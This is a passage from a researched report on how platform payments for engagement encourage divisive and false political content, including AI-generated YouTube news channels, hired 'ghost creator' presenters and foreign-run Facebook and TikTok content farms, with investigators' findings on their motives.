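Earlier studies found that emotional posts get more engagement, but this might be because people follow emotional accounts. The chronological list largely addresses that objection because it contains only posts from accounts each participant had chosen to follow.

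Payment cannot explain much of the difference either, because the audit took place about five months before Twitter began sharing advertising revenue with ordinary users. Ranking can evidently favour hostile posts even when a platform pays hardly anyone for them.

Participants said they wanted the political tweets chosen by the algorithm less than those in the chronological feed. Yet Twitter's own experiments, which Milli and colleagues cite, found that people spent more time on the site when tweets were ranked by engagement. That extra time still earns money for accounts paid by the view.

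The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey and more often Democrats (56% against 43%), and ten tweets is a small sample of anyone's feed. The audit may also understate the long-run effect, because if posters have already learned what the algorithm rewards, their angrier tweets will appear in the chronological list too. The audit measured anger, partisanship and hostility, but not whether the ranking favoured falsehoods.

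### What happens when the pay changes

Few studies isolate the effect of payment. The cleanest is *Incentivizing Engagement* (Balbuzanov, Gars and colleagues, 2025), a field experiment with a Kenyan news site whose freelance writers chose their own subjects. From September 2017 to January 2018, 72 writers stayed on the existing contract of 100 Kenyan shillings, or about $0.96, for each published article. Another 74, assigned at random, moved to pay per click. They got nothing for an article with fewer than 400 views, a steep rate between 400 and 800 views, and about 12 US cents for each further thousand.

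Under payment by the view, views per article tripled. The share of articles about politics rose by 33 percentage points relative to the other group, while the share of local reporting fell by 19 points. Headlines contained 17% fewer positive words, and the body text was 58% more negative on average. There was weaker evidence that hateful, harassing or profane language increased. Both groups wrote for the same site and the same readers, so the contract must have caused the shift, although readers' tastes explain why writers shifted towards politics in particular.

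The size of the effect may not carry over to calmer times, because the experiment overlapped with a disputed presidential election. The change in tone may also be partly due to the change in subject. The researchers measured tone by counting positive and negative words, and even a fair report on an election dispute will contain more negative words than a report on a school opening.

Pay per click also reduced output by 74%. Writers spent more time on preparation each day and earned 54% more per article, but they published so much less that their total earnings fell by 49%. The drop in output came mainly from writers who disliked risk, because a human-written article takes time and could now earn nothing. An operator whose videos cost $1 each runs far less of that risk, and would probably choose subjects as the Kenyan writers did without publishing less.

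Evidence from China also suggests that payment shifts writers towards popular subjects. In September 2007, the web portal Sina announced that it would give bloggers half the advertising revenue from their pages. *Ad Revenue and Content Commercialization* (Sun and Zhu, 2013) used 4.4 million posts from before and after the change to compare 4,200 bloggers who joined with 26,974 who did not. The share of popular content rose by about 13 percentage points more among those who joined than among the others. About half of this increase came from posts about the stock market, salacious material and celebrities.

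The effect did not fade during the period studied. Bloggers who already planned to seek more readers may have been the most likely to join, but Sun and Zhu found similar results using several statistical methods meant to correct for this. They also found that the quality of participants' posts improved, so payment can increase popularity without lowering quality.

Results from TikTok are less worrying. In May 2023 the platform began to pay for videos longer than a minute under the Creativity Program, a forerunner of its present scheme. Corso, Pierri and de Francisci Morales (2024), in *Conspiracy Theories and Where to Find Them on TikTok*, sampled about 10,000 American videos from each of the months before and after the change. The share of long videos rose from 0.39% to 1.03%. In their larger collection of long videos, the share containing conspiracy theories stayed at around 0.1%.

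After TikTok made video length a condition of payment, people changed the length of their videos, but there was no visible shift towards conspiracy theories. Corso and colleagues identified conspiracy videos by hashtag, which misses many, and they describe the result as a correlation. A platform-wide average could also hide a change among the few accounts that rely on conspiracy content.

Weibo, a Chinese microblogging platform, has tried paying users to correct misinformation. *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation* (2026) estimates that over 90 days, users wrote 139.5% more substantive corrective notes than they would have without payment, and that the notes were of about the same quality. Weibo displayed more than twice as many notes as before, but the researchers estimate that this number would have risen without payment too. It is unclear whether payment led Weibo to display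 more notes or fewer, because the estimated effect ranges from 38% fewer than expected without payment to 19% more.

None of these studies shows that payment makes people post more falsehoods about politics. The multitask argument gives a good reason to expect it, and the owners in Veles are an example of it. A direct test would follow partisan accounts before and after a platform starts or stops paying them. *Characterizing Alternative Monetization Strategies on YouTube* (2022) suggested similar research on how creators' other income changes when they join or lose their place in YouTube's revenue-sharing scheme.

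### What audiences want anyway

Partisans would want partisan material even if nobody earned money from it. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each participant's tweets by what that person said they wanted to see. The new list was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Other research they cite found that people often reach extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and outside links, which suggests that many went looking for them.

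Users' taste for toxic posts also limits what a change to the feed can achieve. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports a large platform experiment that reduced the number of toxic political posts people viewed and shared. But users also became less active overall, and the proportion of toxic posts among those they shared did not fall, except among users who had seen the most toxic posts beforehand. Lower activity is a problem for a platform that depends on advertising. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) explains that such a platform needs people to see as many advertisements as possible, and harmful posts may be among those that keep them there.

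Creators with a loyal enough audience may not need the platform's money. *Characterizing Alternative Monetization Strategies on YouTube* found that many creators of far-right and "manosphere" (broadly, anti-feminist) videos earned enough outside YouTube's advertising to continue without it. This would probably be harder for a synthetic channel that strangers come across in a feed, since few viewers have any attachment to it.

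Relying on loyal viewers can also encourage accuracy. A channel that depends on returning subscribers could lose them if they catch it lying, and the better posts on Sina may partly reflect bloggers trying to keep their readers. But this only works if viewers discover the falsehood and the operator cares about keeping the channel. Someone who runs dozens of accounts and drops the ones that fail has little reputation to protect. Such an operator doesn't need a settled political position either, and one hired YouTube presenter switched sides.

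Advertisers might limit divisive content by refusing to appear beside it, but Check My Ads, a group that campaigns on digital advertising, found that the brand-safety rules of X's old revenue-sharing scheme were vague. A user whose post went too far might lose the money from it but could try again. The group wrote that a user who got "the depravity just right" would earn enough to pay the month's rent.

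In AIR Media-Tech's figures, the small group of news and politics channels had a slightly higher median RPM than channels overall, although people often say that advertisers pay less to appear beside politics. Even if political videos earned a third less per view, 50% more views would make up the difference, and a divisive subject may well attract them.

X's managers have acted as though payment matters, at least for people with no stake in the politics they post about. In March 2026 the company planned to stop paying overseas accounts for posts on American politics, after a feature that displayed users' locations had revealed that some popular "American" accounts were run from countries such as India, Kenya and Nigeria. X executive Nikita Bier told users abroad that they could keep commenting, but "We just won't send money overseas for that content", according to Engadget's *X is changing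 its revenue-sharing policy*. Users objected that the change would also hurt honest accounts that post in English, and Musk paused it before it took effect, as Roboin Blog (2026) reported. It is therefore unknown how many of the accounts would have kept posting without pay.

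## How have AI-made political channels on YouTube operated?

Investigators have described how several groups of AI-made political channels on YouTube worked, in reports published between July 2025 and September 2026. Some of the channels attacked Canada's Liberals, Britain's Labour Party or leading American Democrats. Others attacked Donald Trump, and some had no consistent political line.

In most cases the investigators could see only the videos and their public titles, view counts and upload times. This makes it fairly easy to establish a channel's size and methods, but the operators' motives are much harder to establish because the investigators had no access to payment records.

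### Election stories in Canada and Britain

Canada held a federal election on 28 April 2025. Mark Carney's Liberals won a minority government, and a few districts were too close to call on the night. Soon afterwards, channels posing as Canadian news outlets were announcing dramatic recounts. DFRLab's *AI-generated news channels spread election fraud and separatist narratives in Canada*, published in July 2025, identified 42 of them. (DFRLab is the Digital Forensic Research Lab of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.)

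The researchers sorted 771 of the videos by title, and the recount was the most common subject. Two videos announced that Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader, had won a recount. Another 23 cast doubt on the voting. Some described an unexplained surge of advance votes for the Liberals in Halton Hills, although Elections Canada did not publish advance votes by party. Seventeen videos claimed that Vancouver South had missing ballots or more ballots than registered voters. No district had that name in the 2025 election, because Vancouver South had been redrawn and renamed. DFRLab thinks the AI that wrote the scripts may have made up the incident.

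The channels leaned towards the Conservatives. The researchers compared sentences about each leader with sample positive and negative sentences, a measure they call approximate, and found that the scripts treated Carney less favourably than Poilievre or Danielle Smith, the premier of Alberta. The channels also shared material. Three posted a story about Carney in tears over a ruling by the governor general, with the same title and nearly the same wording, and the most popular version drew 220,000 views. Together, the 42 channels had more than 5 million views before YouTube suspended most of them.

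The British channels reached far more people. Reset Tech, a non-profit that investigates online manipulation, found more than 150 channels spreading false stories against Labour, with almost 1.2 billion views in total in 2025. The Guardian reported these figures in December 2025, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre relayed them in *YouTube channels spreading fake, anti-Labour videos viewed 1.2bn times in 2025* (2025). The British channels averaged about 8 million views each, compared with about 120,000 for the Canadian channels, many of which did not last long after the election.

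### Wars, tariffs and naval battles

Other networks followed international crises. On 2 January 2026 a channel called Expert News falsely reported that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv in Ukraine. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (March 2026) describes 26 channels in English and Russian, including Expert News. Other videos from the group falsely reported strikes on military sites in the Polish city of Rzeszów and an imminent break between Russia and Azerbaijan. The channels mixed these made-up stories with accurate summaries of negotiations and protests, narrated in the same neutral tone, so a viewer who checked one story and found it true might well believe the next.

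The 26 channels' total of more than 1.8 billion views is a poor measure of the audience for false war reports. One channel accounts for over a billion of those views. The total also covers each account's full history, and the oldest account dates from 2007. DFRLab suspects that operators converted some older accounts into content farms in 2025, so part of the total may come from videos posted before then. The British figure covers a single year, so it is not directly comparable with this total.

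Several of the channels changed subject together. In the summer and autumn of 2025 they covered tension between Armenia and Azerbaijan. By winter they had switched to Ukraine and American foreign policy, and some later moved on to Iran. Eight channels stopped posting at the same time and then resumed together. DFRLab considers the pattern consistent with an operator testing which conflict draws the most viewers, much as the Chinese video makers in the Queensland study tested formats.

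*The Infinite Slop Machine* (Neylan, Nazari and colleagues, May 2026) describes at least 29 accounts and more than 7,300 videos from March to December 2025. Twenty of the accounts, which had little in common politically with the recount channels, aimed mainly at Canadians. They attacked Trump's tariffs and presented Canada and China as strong and the United States and Europe as weak. Most of their videos drew between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and a few came close to a million.

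The remaining accounts, with names ending in "Hub" or "Updates", mostly covered the Philippines. They repeatedly reported clashes between Philippine and Malaysian warships, which both navies denied, and claimed that Hungary was leaving the European Union to join BRICS, the bloc led by Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. The titles often glorified the Philippines, but the researchers found no clear or coherent message in the videos. That fits a business seeking clicks better than it fits propaganda, which needs a message.

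### From headline to upload

All these networks made their videos in much the same way. Operators picked subjects that people were already searching for. For example, Google searches for Alberta separatism peaked in the week of the Canadian election, and separatism became one of the main subjects of the fake Canadian news channels.

A language model then writes the script. On at least one of the Ukraine-war channels, the video descriptions still contained parts of the model's replies, including its suggestions for further edits, so it seems nobody had read the descriptions before publication.

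The operator also uses software to make the voice and pictures. Most of the videos that Neylan and colleagues studied seem to have been made with InVideo, a commercial tool that assembles narration, subtitles and stock footage, and many still showed its logo. Five of the Ukraine-war channels had synthetic newsreaders at digital news desks. The thumbnail, the small picture viewers see before clicking, is usually an AI image of a politician with an exaggerated expression.

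Channels then copy one another's stories, which gives each story another chance of being recommended by YouTube. On 17 December 2025, Canada Pressroom, one of the anti-tariff channels, announced that a Canadian decision about Gripen fighter jets had stunned Washington and NATO. Ten days later, New Desk Updates, from the group that covered the Philippines, posted much the same story. In the Ukraine-war network, some videos on one channel still carried another channel's branding.

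The channels in *The Infinite Slop Machine* typically posted about two videos a day, and some posted up to nine. Many of the videos spread to Facebook pages and obscure news blogs. It is unclear how much of this the operators did themselves.

Some operators also give their synthetic presenters credentials. In *Pundit by Prompt*, a report for the network-analysis company Graphika, Sadek and Turner (2026) found more than 300 accounts and pages on YouTube, Facebook, TikTok, X and smaller sites that posted or promoted recurring AI personas and deepfakes of public figures commenting on world affairs. Euronews' *AI-generated 'experts' front German-language political video network* (2026) describes a smaller network of 47 YouTube channels that used artificial presenters to discuss wars, geopolitics and German politics. Their videos had more than 7.5 million views.

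### Hired presenters in Canada

Some operators used people only to present the videos. These hired presenters, known as ghost creators, read supplied scripts under invented identities. In late 2025, the Canadian Press news agency found three channels of misleading Canadian commentary whose hosts advertised themselves elsewhere as voiceover artists or presenters, according to Calgary Journal's *Spam videos use actors to spread false Canadian political news* (2025).

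In *Slopaganda*, Ross, Steel and colleagues (2026) started from one of those channels, Canadian Reporter, and searched YouTube for others with nearly identical titles. They narrowed the results to 20 channels that promoted the secession of Alberta, an oil-rich province with a real independence movement. The channels had almost 40 million views over about a year. Five used human presenters, and the rest used synthetic voices or avatars.

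The presenters claimed to be Canadian, but their mistakes gave them away. One called the Alberta Prosperity Project the "Atlanta prosperity project". Another read the stage direction "cough" aloud. A voice actor in Pennsylvania described conversations he had supposedly had with people in small towns in British Columbia.

The most popular video on Canadian Reporter, with 710,000 views, said that 65% of Albertans openly supported separation or even American statehood. No published poll contains that figure. Ross and colleagues transcribed 4,474 videos, cut them into one-minute segments and used language models to classify each segment. In videos that mentioned Alberta, about 65% of the segments on the fake channels presented the province as unfairly treated, compared with 40% on genuine secessionist channels. About 7% of the segments on the fake channels favoured joining the United States,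 compared with 0.6% on the genuine ones.

The researchers flagged the channels as a potential covert influence operation and called political influence a plausible aim, but said they could not establish the channels' origin or intent. Within weeks, reporters at the Canadian broadcaster CBC had traced some of them. Eric Szeto, one of the reporters, described the search in Buffalo Toronto Public Media's *Report exposes overseas YouTube misinformation network cashing in on US-Canadian tensions* (2026). Some of the Twitter accounts linked to the channels originated in the Netherlands, but this was only a clue. The team then found one of the men who appeared on screen, a voice actor from Calgary. He had recorded a script about Alberta separatism as an audition and heard nothing back, and the recording later appeared on YouTube. He gave the reporters the contacts and scripts he had received from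 his recruiters in the Netherlands.

Three other presenters turned out to be Americans. One of them, a former professional golfer in Indiana, said he hadn't known he was part of a misinformation campaign.

Szeto's team concluded that the operators wanted money and that no government was behind them. According to DutchNews.nl's *Dutch trio behind wave of fake Canadian propaganda videos* (2026), the investigators identified three Dutch nationals with links to an online course that teaches people to earn money from anonymous YouTube channels. One admitted to the Dutch broadcaster BNR that he was involved, and the other two denied involvement. The group behind the course denied intending to influence politics or having any connection with the separatists.

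This is good evidence for the channels that CBC traced, but Szeto said only that "at least three" had Dutch connections. The others followed the same template and may have had the same owners, or owners who had taken the same course. Any of them could also have had a different purpose.

### Stories of collapse in Democratic states

In January 2026, Donald Trump posted two clips from a YouTube channel that falsely claimed Walmart was closing hundreds of stores in California. The channel consisted mostly of AI-made videos about companies leaving the state, empty grocery shelves and teachers resigning in large numbers. *The AI 'news' accounts hyping a blue-state dystopia* (Tani, August 2026) described a genre of such videos about states and cities run by Democrats. Some claimed that General Motors and Ford were shutting factories in California, where neither company has had one for decades.

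A channel called New York Reports built a false story from true ones when it announced that Wells Fargo was leaving California for Florida and taking $16 billion with it. The video combined local news about a branch closing in Iowa with a Bloomberg article about a large new office in South Florida. Its thumbnail carried a made-up quote in which California's governor, Gavin Newsom, admitted defeat in obscene terms. The video drew nearly 300,000 views. Another of the channel's videos, which got 200,000 views, falsely claimed that JP Morgan had left New York for good. The bank had cut staff in the city but kept its headquarters there.

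Most of these channels drew little attention and soon stopped posting. Governor Newsom's office said it had worked with YouTube to identify more than 700 accounts, which YouTube then removed, though not all of them carried invented news about California. Tani emailed an address connected to New York Reports for comment and got no answer. In this first report, he did not establish who owned the channels, and some people close to Newsom privately suspected a foreign power.

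### The network that paid $26 a video

Jeremy Carrasco and Mason Broxham, who run Riddance AI, a company that tracks AI-made content, noticed the report. They had been following about a dozen channels that used the same kind of script but had real people on camera. The channels were behind the $26 casting call and had drawn more than 45 million views and 90,000 comments since the spring. Tani investigated them with Carrasco and Broxham and published the results in September 2026.

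Each video showed someone at home talking to the camera about current events. One host, "William", was a middle-aged man at a kitchen table. Titles typically named a Democratic politician, followed by a verb in capitals, such as "PANICS" or "CRIES", and then a business closure or a scandal. Riddance AI analysed 622 transcripts and found that the main themes were taxes, budget trouble and companies leaving Democratic-run states, according to TNW's *A political video network hired real actors to read its AI scripts*. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, was the most frequent target.

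Most of the stories started from real events, and the falsehoods were often in the titles. One title said Mamdani was panicking over the closure of Hilton hotels, but the script never said so and argued nearly the opposite. Another said New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had refused to approve a tax of Mamdani's, when she had in fact backed it. A third video claimed the investment firm Citadel had told its staff to go to Miami or leave.

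#### Shared scripts and confused identities

The hosts posed as independent commentators but used the same sentences. Seven accounts used the phrase "here's the part that should stop you cold". Five said that something was "not a rounding error", and five opened with the same greeting and closed with the same farewell. Ten channels used the same ominous piano music. Riddance AI compared the transcripts in pairs and found that two hosts, "Omar" and "Julian", shared 304 script segments.

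Shared stock phrases are weak evidence that the channels were connected, since anyone who asks a language model for a political monologue may get the same ones. The channels' mistakes are stronger evidence. The host of the Julian channel called himself Omar in one video caption, and videos of Omar turned up in Julian's feed. According to his biography, William was married to the host of a channel called Victoria Foster, which had started under another woman's name. When Tani contacted the company in late August, all the websites associated with the hosts went offline on the same afternoon, according to TNW's report on the Riddance AI findings.

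#### Who was paying

The researchers found some of the hosts on freelancing websites. One had also advertised joint cream and a meat thermometer. He told Tani that he was a spokesperson, that the political videos were paid advertisements, and that he did not know who was paying because he dealt with a broker, whom he named as "Casgains".

Caleb Chan built up Casgains Academy, a financial YouTube channel, while he was a student at the University of Chicago. He later co-founded Virelox, the company that placed the casting calls. Before Virelox turned to politics, clients paid it to set up channels and make them popular, and Chan took credit for part of the success of Cluely, an AI app that helps people through job interviews.

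Another host, by contrast, said the channels he appeared on were his own and expressed his own views, which he described as libertarian socialist. He admitted lying about where he lived. He said he used AI for some videos and had people in the Philippines edit them. When Tani asked why his channels were connected to the others, he stopped replying.

A Casgains-branded dashboard that anyone could reach through a Google search tracked William, Julian, Omar, Victoria Foster and several other channels under the label "anti-Dem". So Chan's business was monitoring the second host's channels alongside the rest, whatever the host believed about them.

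The dashboard also showed that 80% of Victoria Foster's viewers were male and 80% were over 55, most of them over 65. The figures for William, Julian and Omar were almost the same. Tani attributes the rise of such videos partly to older people and to viewers who have given up cable television. Riddance AI found that the commenters overlapped heavily with the audiences of other right-leaning channels, which suggests that most of the commenters were real. Broxham acknowledged that they might instead belong to a fake network too sophisticated for his team to detect.

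#### The presenter who changed sides

One bearded host first appeared on a channel that attacked Trump. Its videos claimed that doctors had exposed signs of dementia in the president and that the Supreme Court had shut down his lawyer. The Supreme Court story drew about 129,000 views. By May, fewer of the channel's videos were becoming popular, and it stopped posting. A few weeks later, the same host appeared on New York Reports, by then a pro-Trump channel. He now wore a T-shirt instead of button-up shirts and sweaters, and appeared in daily videos about the troubles of Mamdani, Newsom and other Democrats.

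The switch shows that the presenter's opinions on camera were for hire. It is weaker evidence that the network's owner didn't care which side he was on, because that only follows if the same owner ran both channels. Virelox denied any affiliation with New York Reports. The anti-Trump channel does have ties to the network, since William's page of links led to it and a website named its host as a co-founder alongside Omar, but it is not among the channels that Tani lists from the dashboard.

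#### The company's answer

Chan said in a statement that Virelox was an independent digital media publisher with a team of more than 50 scriptwriters, editors, researchers and hosts. He said it did not work for political campaigns, ideological organisations or paying clients, and did not use deepfake avatars, synthetic newsreaders or spam bots. He did not answer a further list of questions, and the company took its website down.

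YouTube terminated 20 channels for spam after the article appeared, including all 13 named in it. Chan then confirmed the article's details but called it a "hit piece", according to Semafor's *YouTube cracks down on 'ghost creators'* (2026). He now described a studio of 97 people producing exposés of "hypocritical socialists" like Mamdani. No further findings about the network seem to have come out since the November midterms, so it is unclear whether the business has continued under other names.

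### How can profit be told from propaganda?

The table sets out what the investigators learned about each network's politics and motive.

| Network | Views | Political line | Evidence about money and motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian recount channels | More than 5 million | Against the Liberals | DFRLab points to the higher advertising revenue that Western audiences are believed to bring |
| British channels | Almost 1.2 billion in 2025 | Against Labour | The Guardian describes opportunists seeking a profit |
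| Ukraine-war channels | More than 1.8 billion over the accounts' lifetimes | No steady line | DFRLab saw advertisements but could not confirm payment |
| *The Infinite Slop Machine* accounts | Up to almost 1 million for one video | Against Trump's tariffs, or flattering to the Philippines | Neylan and colleagues could not establish a motive |
| Alberta channels | Almost 40 million | For secession, sometimes for joining the US | CBC traced at least three to the Netherlands and concluded that the motive was money |
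| Videos about Democratic states | Up to nearly 300,000 for one video | Against Democratic governors and mayors | Owners mostly unidentified |
| Virelox channels | More than 45 million | Against Democrats | Casting calls, dashboard and the founder's own statements |

DFRLab was right not to treat ads on the war channels' videos as proof that the channels' owners earned anything, because YouTube may keep all the ad money from a video. The owners may have been earning well, or still waiting to qualify for a share.

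A one-sided message also doesn't show whether a channel's operator wants political influence or views. Ross and colleagues thought the heavy exaggeration on the Alberta channels pointed towards political influence, but people who want views have the same reason to exaggerate, as the site owners in Veles did. For the channels CBC traced, its findings fit the pursuit of views better.

Production methods are just as ambiguous. Neylan and colleagues compare their networks to Shadow Play, an earlier Chinese influence operation on YouTube that also produced geopolitical videos quickly. Hired presenters are also common in campaigns with a political client. Bensinger and Thompson report on the progressive group that paid for videos about the cost of living, as well as similar campaigns to promote a Republican candidate for mayor of Los Angeles and to call for tighter regulation of AI.

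Neylan and colleagues suggest that an operator might publish aimless videos now to build an audience and introduce propaganda later. They have no evidence that this happened and found no link to any state, but the current videos could not rule out such a plan. This is why their summary can refer to a coordinated influence operation while their conclusion leaves open whether the aim was influence or revenue.

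Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that in the autumn of 2026 Russian operators used bots to inflate the view counts of AI-fabricated clips on X in which well-known actors and musicians appeared to attack Democrats. Views from ordinary bots would earn an account nothing under X's new payment scheme. Paying for them makes sense if the aim is to make a story look popular.

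Even this test has exceptions. On the Alberta channels, the most active commenters appeared on as many as 13 channels and responded within minutes of an upload. These accounts may have been automated, but a content farm might use automated comments to make its videos look lively, just as a propagandist would.

In the Virelox case, the decisive evidence came from outside the videos. Riddance AI at first suspected a political organisation, and the scripts alone could not have ruled one out. The presenter's answer, the dashboard and the casting calls connected the channels to Chan, and his later confirmation left little doubt about who was responsible. A commercial motive is likely because his company had been selling views before it made political videos, and he had boasted online about reach and growth. The company also said it had no political clients, which, if true, rules out the most obvious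 alternative source of income.

No one has published the network's earnings. Tani writes that a small media organisation with videos this popular can make tens or even hundreds of thousands of dollars a month. At the $2.60 per thousand views that AIR Media-Tech found for news channels, 45 million views would bring in about $117,000 over the whole period if YouTube was paying all the channels. The lower end of Tani's range therefore seems more realistic for this network.

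Chan's claim to be a political crusader may be sincere. He studied politics, and he could dislike Mamdani and also make money from videos about him. But he made the claim only after the exposure, when a political motive looked better than a financial one, and it is hard to reconcile with his earlier description of the company as a publisher of "in-depth commentary". Keeping the channels going at a loss would have been good evidence that he meant it, but YouTube closed them before he faced that choice.

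YouTube could answer part of the question for the other networks, because it knows which channels it paid, how much it paid them, and which country the money went to.

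## What has paid engagement produced on Facebook, TikTok and X?

Facebook, TikTok and X keep their payment records as private as YouTube does, so outsiders can seldom prove that a platform paid a particular account. The conditions for payment are better known. Facebook pays for pictures and text as well as video, TikTok's main scheme pays only for videos of at least a minute, and X paid for engagement from its own subscribers until the summer of 2026. These differences help explain why AI pictures did so well on Facebook and fake war footage did so well on X.

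### Facebook before 2026

Jestin Coler, an American, ran hoax sites in his spare time for nearly a decade. Like the site owners in Veles, he drew readers from Facebook and earned money from advertisers. He said he made five figures a month. That business became harder after Meta made links less visible, Silverman (2025) reported for the investigative newsroom ProPublica in *As Facebook abandons fact-checking, it’s also offering bonuses for viral content*. Once Facebook began paying bonuses for popular posts, people could earn money without running a website or writing a story.

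The AI pictures that Koebler investigated in 2024 needed neither. In one lesson he describes, an instructor speaking Hindi points to a picture of a starving old man covered in insects. The instructor says the post got 700 likes within a few hours and "must have earned $100", because, he says, Facebook pays $100 per 1,000 likes. At that rate, 700 likes would earn $70. He was guessing a stranger's income from the like count, so the lesson is poor evidence of what such pictures earned. But Koebler's reporting supports the claim that Facebook was paying people to make them.

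The instructor also recommended a page of pictures of houses shaped like roosters and giraffes, because its traffic came mainly from the United States, where advertising rates are high. Someone who speaks no English can make these pictures. Fact-checkers rarely examine this kind of material because it contains no claim to verify, so Meta's rule against paying for posts that fact-checkers had labelled false did little to stop it.

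In January 2025, ProPublica compiled a list of 95 Facebook pages that regularly posted invented headlines, often about divisive subjects. People outside the United States managed most of the pages, and all 95 together had more than 7.7 million followers. One post claimed that Elon Musk had bought the news channel MSNBC and included an AI-generated picture of him holding the contract. It drew more than 11,000 reactions, shares and comments.

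Meta removed 81 of the pages for using fake accounts or posing as American, but would not say whether it had paid any of them. Meta may have paid most of the 95 pages, but this is unconfirmed. The operators in two cases said they were not being paid. A woman in the southern United States said that Meta had penalised her page for false posts so often that it could not earn money. She called the end of Meta's American fact-checking programme "great information".

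The other operator ran pages linked to SpaceXMania, a site of made-up celebrity stories. A man who said he worked for the site told ProPublica that it was not in Meta's payment scheme and earned $500 to $1,500 a month from web advertisements. More than half of its visitors came from Facebook. He said the stories were written to appeal to "conservatives and far-right groups who are predisposed to believe certain narratives". If his account is accurate, the work was worthwhile without payments from Meta because Facebook supplied readers for free.

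A British network combined several kinds of income. *Undue Influence*, Denkinson's investigation for Byline Times, traced it to one man in Liverpool. In 2018 he launched a Facebook page that supported Brexit and Boris Johnson. He later renamed it British Updates and turned to anti-immigrant posts, and it now has 173,000 followers. Six related pages have another 451,000. Most of them send readers to his website, which has more advertisements than articles. The exception, Get Labour Out, links to merchandise and to a fundraising page that had collected £1,398. It also posted six videos of young "campaigners" who appear to be AI-generated.

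Denkinson shows that the man had ways to earn money from his followers, but does not show that Facebook or TikTok paid him. He had also been campaigning for years, so he is a less obvious example of political indifference than the teenagers in Veles.

### Who Facebook was paying in 2026

Facebook paid nearly $3 billion to about 16.2 million accounts in 2025, according to Australian Broadcasting Corporation (ABC) findings reported in EMARKETER's *Meta monetization checks keep flowing to pages that break its rules*. That averages about $185 per account for the year. ABC found that some of the money went to pages that appeared to break Meta's content rules. One recipient it identified, an Australian whose recent videos cover replacement theory, had been earning from the scheme since September 2025. His case is good evidence that Facebook pays for divisive politics, but he is a real person who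 takes part in protests, not a content farm.

Some people who make AI political content for foreign audiences do not share its politics. A man in Pakistan told the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) that he earned around $1,500 a month from a single Facebook page that showed Islamophobic AI videos to people in Britain. He is a devout Muslim and also runs accounts that share verses from the Quran. According to DESIblitz, one of his most prominent pages, Britain Today, had 192,000 followers, and he said he ran the business mainly to survive financially.

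The $1,500 is his own figure, so it doesn't prove what Facebook paid him. If it is right, that one page earned nearly 100 times the average for a paid account. A political motive is hard to believe because he was attacking his own religion.

Shopifreaks' *Meta’s creator program pays Indonesian accounts* (2026) summarises a similar case from Indonesia, which the Guardian reported in August 2026. A woman in West Java posted AI-generated images and questions about Islam in Facebook groups about the Australian politician Pauline Hanson and the American activist Charlie Kirk. She said she did not follow politics in those countries or know who their leaders were. She found some groups through Facebook's recommendations and others through chats where creators exchange tips on which groups pay best. The Guardian reported that Meta's creator programme was paying such accounts, so the evidence of payment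 is stronger here than for the pages ProPublica reported on.

The commercial network in Sri Lanka that ISD investigated with the Bureau had built its own pages and groups, unlike the woman in West Java, who could rely on groups that other people had built. The network had more than 100 pages and groups, with over 1.6 million followers. The man whom the investigators identified as its operator claimed to have earned $300,000 through Facebook pages, according to Tamil Guardian's *Sri Lankan influencer cashes in on UK anti-migrant disinformation*. No published payment record supports that claim. He told the Bureau that he targeted old people "because they are the ones who don't like immigrants", according to DeSmog's *Sri Lankan ‘Grifters’ Pumping Out AI ‘Energy Policy Rage Bait’* (2026). Frontpage reports that he has denied wrongdoing and said that he does not run disinformation campaigns.

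This kind of business continued after the exposure in November 2025. By April 2026, DeSmog had found Sri Lankan pages using AI posts about energy policy to anger British readers. In May, the BBC linked more anti-immigration pages to Sri Lanka, including "Great British People", which claimed to be in Yorkshire, according to Daily FT's *BBC links Sri Lanka to AI anti-immigration content targeting UK* (2026).

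The older business of drawing readers to websites that carry advertisements also continues. In *Facebook's News Slop Economy*, Lavigne, Desblancs-Patel and colleagues (2026) traced 340 foreign-run Facebook pages that published invented news in Canada, the United States, Britain and elsewhere in Europe. They conclude that the pages were run for advertising revenue, some of it from Canadian advertisers who did not know what they were funding. The fact-checking charity Full Fact found pages that posted AI-generated photographs of British politicians, with links in the comments to longer versions of the stories surrounded by advertisements. Full Fact could not establish whether these pages also earned money from Meta.

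### How AI Forensics found its TikTok accounts

The largest study of AI-made material on TikTok is by Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) of AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms. They followed accounts that they called "agentic", meaning any account that used generative AI to automate the making of posts and tested quickly and repeatedly what would spread. The researchers mostly inferred this from what the accounts posted and how often. The term is misleading because an AI agent is usually understood to be a language model that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal. The researchers did not show that software was running an account by itself, and a person may well have chosen each prompt.

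To find the accounts, the researchers trained TikTok's recommendation system to show them AI videos. They opened a new account, watched a few dozen known AI-made posts, and then scrolled the feed for two hours on each of three days in July and August 2025. They watched anything that looked AI-made to the end and skipped everything else within five seconds. They then exported the viewing history and removed the accounts that did not post AI material. This left 383 accounts, 354 of which they visited every day for a month from 13 August.

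The method finds what TikTok is promoting, including new accounts that nobody has reported on, but it also finds more of whatever the researchers have just watched. Their feed had many sexualised videos of women, and many videos in Italian because they were working from Italy. The sample therefore can't show what share of TikTok's AI videos are political.

The 43,798 posts then visible on the 354 accounts had drawn more than 4.5 billion views. Only 9,898 of them were from the month of monitoring, when more than a third of the accounts posted nothing new. The posts averaged about 103,000 views each, but a few very popular ones raised that average considerably.

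The most active account specialised in fake news footage. It uploaded 374 videos in the month, about 12 a day, and they averaged some 23,000 views. None of the ten most active accounts was among the ten with the most views. Toddlers, animals and clickbait stories dominated the most-viewed list, so an operator who cared only about views had no particular reason to choose politics.

One account, realscarytok, imitated broadcasters such as ABC News. Its 1,333 videos drew more than 85 million views before the account became inaccessible in October 2025. Another account shared anti-immigrant scenes alongside posts for and against candidates in Poland's 2025 election.

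TikTok requires people to label realistic AI material. The researchers counted labels on about 25,000 posts from accounts that published nothing but AI content:

| Label | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13,934 | 55.4% |
| TikTok's AI label, added by the creator | 7,630 | 30.3% |
| Creator's own note in the caption or hashtags | 2,946 | 11.7% |
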